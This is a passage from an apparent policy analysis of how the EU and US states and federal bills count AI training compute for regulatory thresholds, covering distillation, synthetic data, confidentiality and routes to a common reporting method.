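N<sub>s</sub> and N<sub>t</sub> are the student's and teacher's parameter counts. D is the number of training tokens, and D<sub>gen</sub> is the number of tokens processed when the student generates its own answers. The first term covers training, the second covers a teacher that scores every training token, and the third covers generation. The formula leaves out the teacher's own training, as the EU annex does. Adapting the second term to the 15 trillion tokens that the teacher wrote in the example gives the same total as the annex, 1.1 × 10^26.

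A common method would still have to define which tokens count. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a 1,000-token problem, and each answer is 4,000 tokens long. Under the study's convention, the model processes the problem once when generating the answers, for a total of 65,000 tokens. Training then processes the problem again with each answer, for a total of 80,000. A developer that counted only the answers would report 64,000 training tokens, a fifth fewer. Neither the Forum nor the Commission specifies which of these tokens to count.

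Developers can also record the compute used by models that score answers. *Thomson* lists the chips that ran these models in separate rows of its compute total. In the larger model's first reinforcement learning stage, scoring used 32 chips and training used 208, so scoring added about 15% to that stage's training compute. The calculation assumes the same utilization for both groups of chips, even though scoring text and training a model are different kinds of work. A common method could require developers to measure utilization separately for each group.

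### Resistance to manipulation and double counting

A developer could lower its total under the Forum's method by moving work into discarded branches or, on the narrower reading, into synthetic data. The broad count of Casper and colleagues prevents the use of synthetic data for this purpose, but it depends more on honest disclosure. A regulator has to know that the teacher model exists, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check for undisclosed training runs.

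Erben and colleagues would create another loophole by letting developers leave minor activities out of detailed tracking if they add up to less than 20% of total compute. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^26 could leave out 19% and report 9.7 × 10^25, unless the regulator asked about the omitted activities. They argue that smaller differences matter less because thresholds distinguish models by factors of ten. That is reasonable for most models, but not for one close to a threshold.

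The narrow methods handle double counting better. If five students share a teacher, the broad method counts the teacher's training five times. Researchers who measure carbon emissions face the same problem. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes counting the teacher's work during distillation toward the student, but not the teacher's original training, which stays with the teacher. It compares this to recycled aluminium, where a manufacturer counts the energy for reprocessing the metal but not the emissions from the original smelter.

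This is essentially the Commission's rule for distillation. It rewards companies for distilling models instead of training new ones from scratch, which is an advantage for emissions accounting but a drawback for a safety law, because a company can get a capable model with a low compute total.

### Confidentiality

A developer can report a single total under any of these methods without publishing the model's design, but a breakdown by stage would reveal more. If a competitor knew that the example model's pre-training took 4.8 × 10^25 operations on 40 trillion tokens, it could divide the operations by six times the tokens to get the model's size, 200 billion parameters. The size of the reinforcement learning stage would also show where the developer was investing.

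Erben and colleagues ask developers to keep detailed evidence for regulators, including cluster specifications, measured utilization, training time and parameter counts. A regulator could use these records to check a compute estimate but would have to protect them. Cloud companies might help confirm the hardware figures, though Erben and colleagues expect some to resist if doing so would expose their clients' confidential information.

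The broad method is also harder to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer would need a total that the teacher's developer may consider a trade secret. The two companies could report separately to the regulator, which would add the figures without showing either company the other's. Otherwise the student's developer would have to estimate the teacher's total from outside, and such estimates can be far off, as public ones for Claude models have been.

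## How could governments adopt one method?

So far, other American states have copied California's wording for counting training compute, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have adapted it. The EU wrote its own rule, and no pending law appears likely to make the two rules match.

| Route | Who decides | What it would unify | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Congress and the president | Most state rules, but not the EU's | FRONTIER Act not passed; about to lapse |
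| State convergence | Each state's legislature, and New York's AI office on details | The wording, but not how courts read it | Four states have almost the same sentence |
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The method for every developer selling in the EU | Apparently unused for training compute |
| Revised EU guidelines | The Commission alone | How the Commission itself counts | Unchanged since July 2025 |
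| International standard | Standards bodies | Only what governments choose to adopt | No known work on counting training compute |

### What a federal law would replace

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI.

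Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

In July, the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The preemption clause in the bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no expiry date. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks.

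Because of the word "new", California could argue that the ban doesn't cover SB 53's duties, which it would say are older than the federal act. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and a ban on enforcing laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that existing ones are included. A court would probably agree with the sponsors, but Congress could avoid the dispute by deleting "new".

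Whistleblower protection isn't on the list of preempted subjects. Connecticut uses its compute threshold only for that protection, so its counting rule would probably remain in force. California's rule probably would too, but only for whistleblower protection. Some developers would therefore have to calculate both a state total and a federal one.

The federal bill's sentence on counting compute is close to California's, with "substantial" in place of "material". Preemption would therefore replace the sentence that several states share with a slightly different one. One agency and the federal courts would interpret it, which is an improvement, but the bill, like the state laws, doesn't address synthetic data, repeated forward passes or estimation methods.

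The bill addresses distillation elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to later models trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs. Because the drafters mentioned a teacher model's outputs there but not in the sentence on counting compute, a court would have good reason to conclude that the compute used to generate those outputs doesn't count.

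### Could the Commerce Department fill the gaps?

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could make regulations on listed subjects, but counting training compute isn't one of them. The Under Secretary could set the format of developers' reports, but none of the reports has to include a compute total. The registration statement for large developers covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

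The official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it, which might also limit what a counting rule could include. A rule that included synthetic data would put the example model above the threshold, and its developer would argue that the official had in effect lowered the threshold. Non-binding guidance would be safer, but since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts don't have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

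The bill's provision for updating the threshold is also odd. Every two years, the official would have to consider whether to raise it, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But such advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute.

As written, the FRONTIER Act would probably preempt the New York AI office's authority over developers' disclosures, which includes the only clear state power to specify how to count training compute. The Act might therefore make a detailed American counting rule less likely. Congress could fix this by authorizing the Under Secretary to specify a method and by requiring large developers to report the compute used in each training stage when they register.

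Under the Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of a covered system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. This process could broaden or narrow the definition, but Congress would have to vote each time training methods made the old one obsolete.

Industry proposals have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed federal framework gave far more detail on preemption than on measurement methods or threshold definitions.

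### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That would align the US threshold with the EU's. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash* that the draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, much as the FRONTIER Act would.

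David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost of compute alone gives his objection some support. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay by chief executive Dario Amodei, would apply the rules only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. If the October draft kept those limits, the law would not cover a start-up until it exceeded one of them, however much compute its models used. Sacks's objection is much stronger if the draft dropped them.

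Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. The main complaints in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) are that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The department also could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organization, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

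A counting method written into the statute in 2026 could also be out of date within a few years, and only Congress could correct it. Anthropic recognized this problem in its June framework, which proposed reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually moving from compute to capabilities, The Decoder reported.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim reports that Cimino also suggested future proposals would address some other complaints.

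A threshold of 10^25 operations would settle the example model's status and move the counting disputes to smaller models. If the law also included Anthropic's size limits, those disputes would mostly concern smaller models made by very large companies, which can afford the records and legal advice.

### Congress after the November election

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act's supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which begins in January 2027.

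The election result doesn't clearly help or hurt a federal counting rule. Trahan is a Democrat but had already drawn significant criticism over preemption before the June draft appeared, according to Roll Call. The Institute for Law & AI expected opposition to the draft from both parties. Even if a new Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged by June 2027, the criteria for substantial modifications would not be due until that December, and they would leave most counting questions open.

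The president can't establish a single method alone, because an executive order can't override a state statute by itself. In early June, Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, and a similar order could tell agencies how to count compute for their own purposes.

### Could the states agree without Congress?

The states already use almost identical wording for how to count training compute, but each state's courts can read it differently. If a New York court decided that compute used to generate synthetic data counts, a California court could find the reasoning persuasive or ignore it.

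New York's AI office could reduce this risk by adopting a counting rule after the state's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Other states could copy the rule into their own laws, or their attorneys general could announce that they would accept totals calculated under it. An announcement wouldn't bind the courts, but it would reassure developers because only the attorney general can sue for penalties in California.

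SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

The department also has to consider whether developers can tell early if the law will cover them, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favor a written counting rule, which the law now lacks. They also weigh against counting the compute used to train a teacher model, which outsiders would struggle to check. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass them.

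California accepts federal standards in place of its own only for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, which developers can then follow instead. Lawmakers could extend this option to compute counts, to let developers use a federal total if a suitable federal counting rule ever existed.

### What the European Commission can change

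The Commission has more control over its counting rule than any American official has over theirs. The AI Act lets it adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules on matters the legislators have assigned to it.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, but it doesn't mention the method of counting.

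Article 53(5) lets the Commission use a delegated act to "detail measurement and calculation methodologies" so that developers' technical documentation is comparable and verifiable, and it specifically mentions training compute and energy use. Such an act could define utilization, choose between estimation methods and say how to count shared pre-training when a developer merges models. Unlike the present guidelines, it would bind every developer that has to supply the documentation.

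This power covers only documentation, so it doesn't directly decide whether a model exceeds 10^25. A developer could, in theory, use the prescribed method for its documentation and another to argue that its model was below the threshold. That argument would be weak, because the Commission would ask why the totals differed, and a court would probably treat the prescribed method as good evidence of what the Act means by computation used in training.

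Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Either can block the act but not rewrite it. The Commission's powers last until August 2029 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission doesn't appear to have used either power for training compute.

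Revising the guidelines would be quicker, since the Commission needed only about three months to finish the current ones. A revision could stop developers from excluding synthetic data they generated and published themselves, but the guidelines would be no more binding than they are now.

Harmonized standards are a third possibility. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For general-purpose models, the presumption applies to developers' duties, including documentation, but not to the classification rule in Article 51. A standard could therefore specify how to document compute, but it wouldn't settle a dispute about the threshold. The two bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems and don't appear to be working on training compute.

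The Commission alone can't remove every difference between the AI Act and the American laws. The Act defines only floating-point operations, so adding integer operations would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council. Recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation, which would make it hard for the Commission to exclude it entirely. So a common rule would probably have to include synthetic data generation, and the American legislatures would have to make the larger change.

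### Are international bodies working on this?

No international body is known to be developing a common method for counting training compute, including the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC and the network of national AI institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal measurement agency NIST, has focused on testing models and has published no counting method. The Trade and Technology Council, where the EU and the United States discussed technology policy until 2024, produced a shared list of AI terms but no counting method.

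A formal international standard usually takes about three years to develop. Training methods can change a great deal in that time, as the growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 has shown. A standard that covered only the arithmetic would last longer than one that listed every training stage, because a multiplication and an addition will still count as two operations when training methods change.

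In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could probably act fastest. It could publish a voluntary method without new legislation, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which would administer the FRONTIER Act. California's Department of Technology could then consider that method in its yearly recommendations. But a voluntary method couldn't make synthetic data count under a statute that excludes it.

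### One report instead of one rule

Full harmonization would mean one counting rule, and perhaps one threshold, in every jurisdiction. This would be simplest for developers, but it would require legislation in both the EU and the US. Under a weaker arrangement, each government would keep its own threshold and counting rule but accept the same itemized report.

The report would list the operations used for each kind of work, as in the example developer's log, and each regulator would add up the entries that its own law counts. If a court later decided that synthetic data counts, California could add that entry to its total without asking the developer for a new calculation.

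Accounting offers a partial precedent. Since 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has accepted foreign companies' accounts prepared under international standards without making them convert the figures to American rules, even though the two sets of standards still differ. A compute report would require less of regulators, since each could calculate the total that its own law requires.

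Governments would have to agree on what belongs in each entry. For example, answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning could go under reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and developers might classify them differently. Governments would also need a common estimation method, or at least a rule requiring developers to state which method they used. Agreeing on these points would still be easier than agreeing on which entries count.

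The Commission could start by publishing a template form for the notification it already requires. New York's office could ask developers to submit the same form with their disclosure statements. Because developers could file the form with both regulators, the regulators would not need a treaty or have to share confidential information with each other. California would need a new statute to make the form compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would need an amendment.

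If only companies that consider themselves above a threshold have to file a report, regulators won't see the close cases. A better test would require a report when the total of every entry that might plausibly count is above the threshold. The example model's total would be 1.3 × 10^26, so its developer would file even though the usual American total is only 8.0 × 10^25. The test should exclude the teacher model's own training, because otherwise a tiny student model trained from a large teacher would need a report too.

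This arrangement would save developers little work, since they can already calculate several totals from one log. It would mainly help regulators, who could see what a developer had left out and compare models on the same basis. The example model's developer still wouldn't know whether SB 53 applies.

### Should the rules be the same at all?

Some differences in counting suit the laws that contain them. A broad count is reasonable in the EU because crossing the threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. Developers have no such chance under the American thresholds, so there is more reason to count only what the statute clearly includes. The Treasury's investment rule requires a count that an outsider can estimate, because an American fund can't be expected to know how many synthetic tokens a Chinese developer discarded.

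A single rule could also put the same mistake in every law. If all governments had followed Heim and Koessler's 2024 advice to leave out post-training, none of their laws would now count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

A common counting rule would have modest benefits, because it would change the status of few models and save large developers very little. A common threshold would matter more, but the EU and the United States may have good reasons to choose different ones.

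These arguments support keeping differences that legislators chose, but they don't support leaving synthetic data unaddressed in the American laws. A company with a model near 10^26 operations has to guess how a court would treat that data. New York's office could answer the question for its own state in 2027, and its answer would be useful even if it differed from the EU's.
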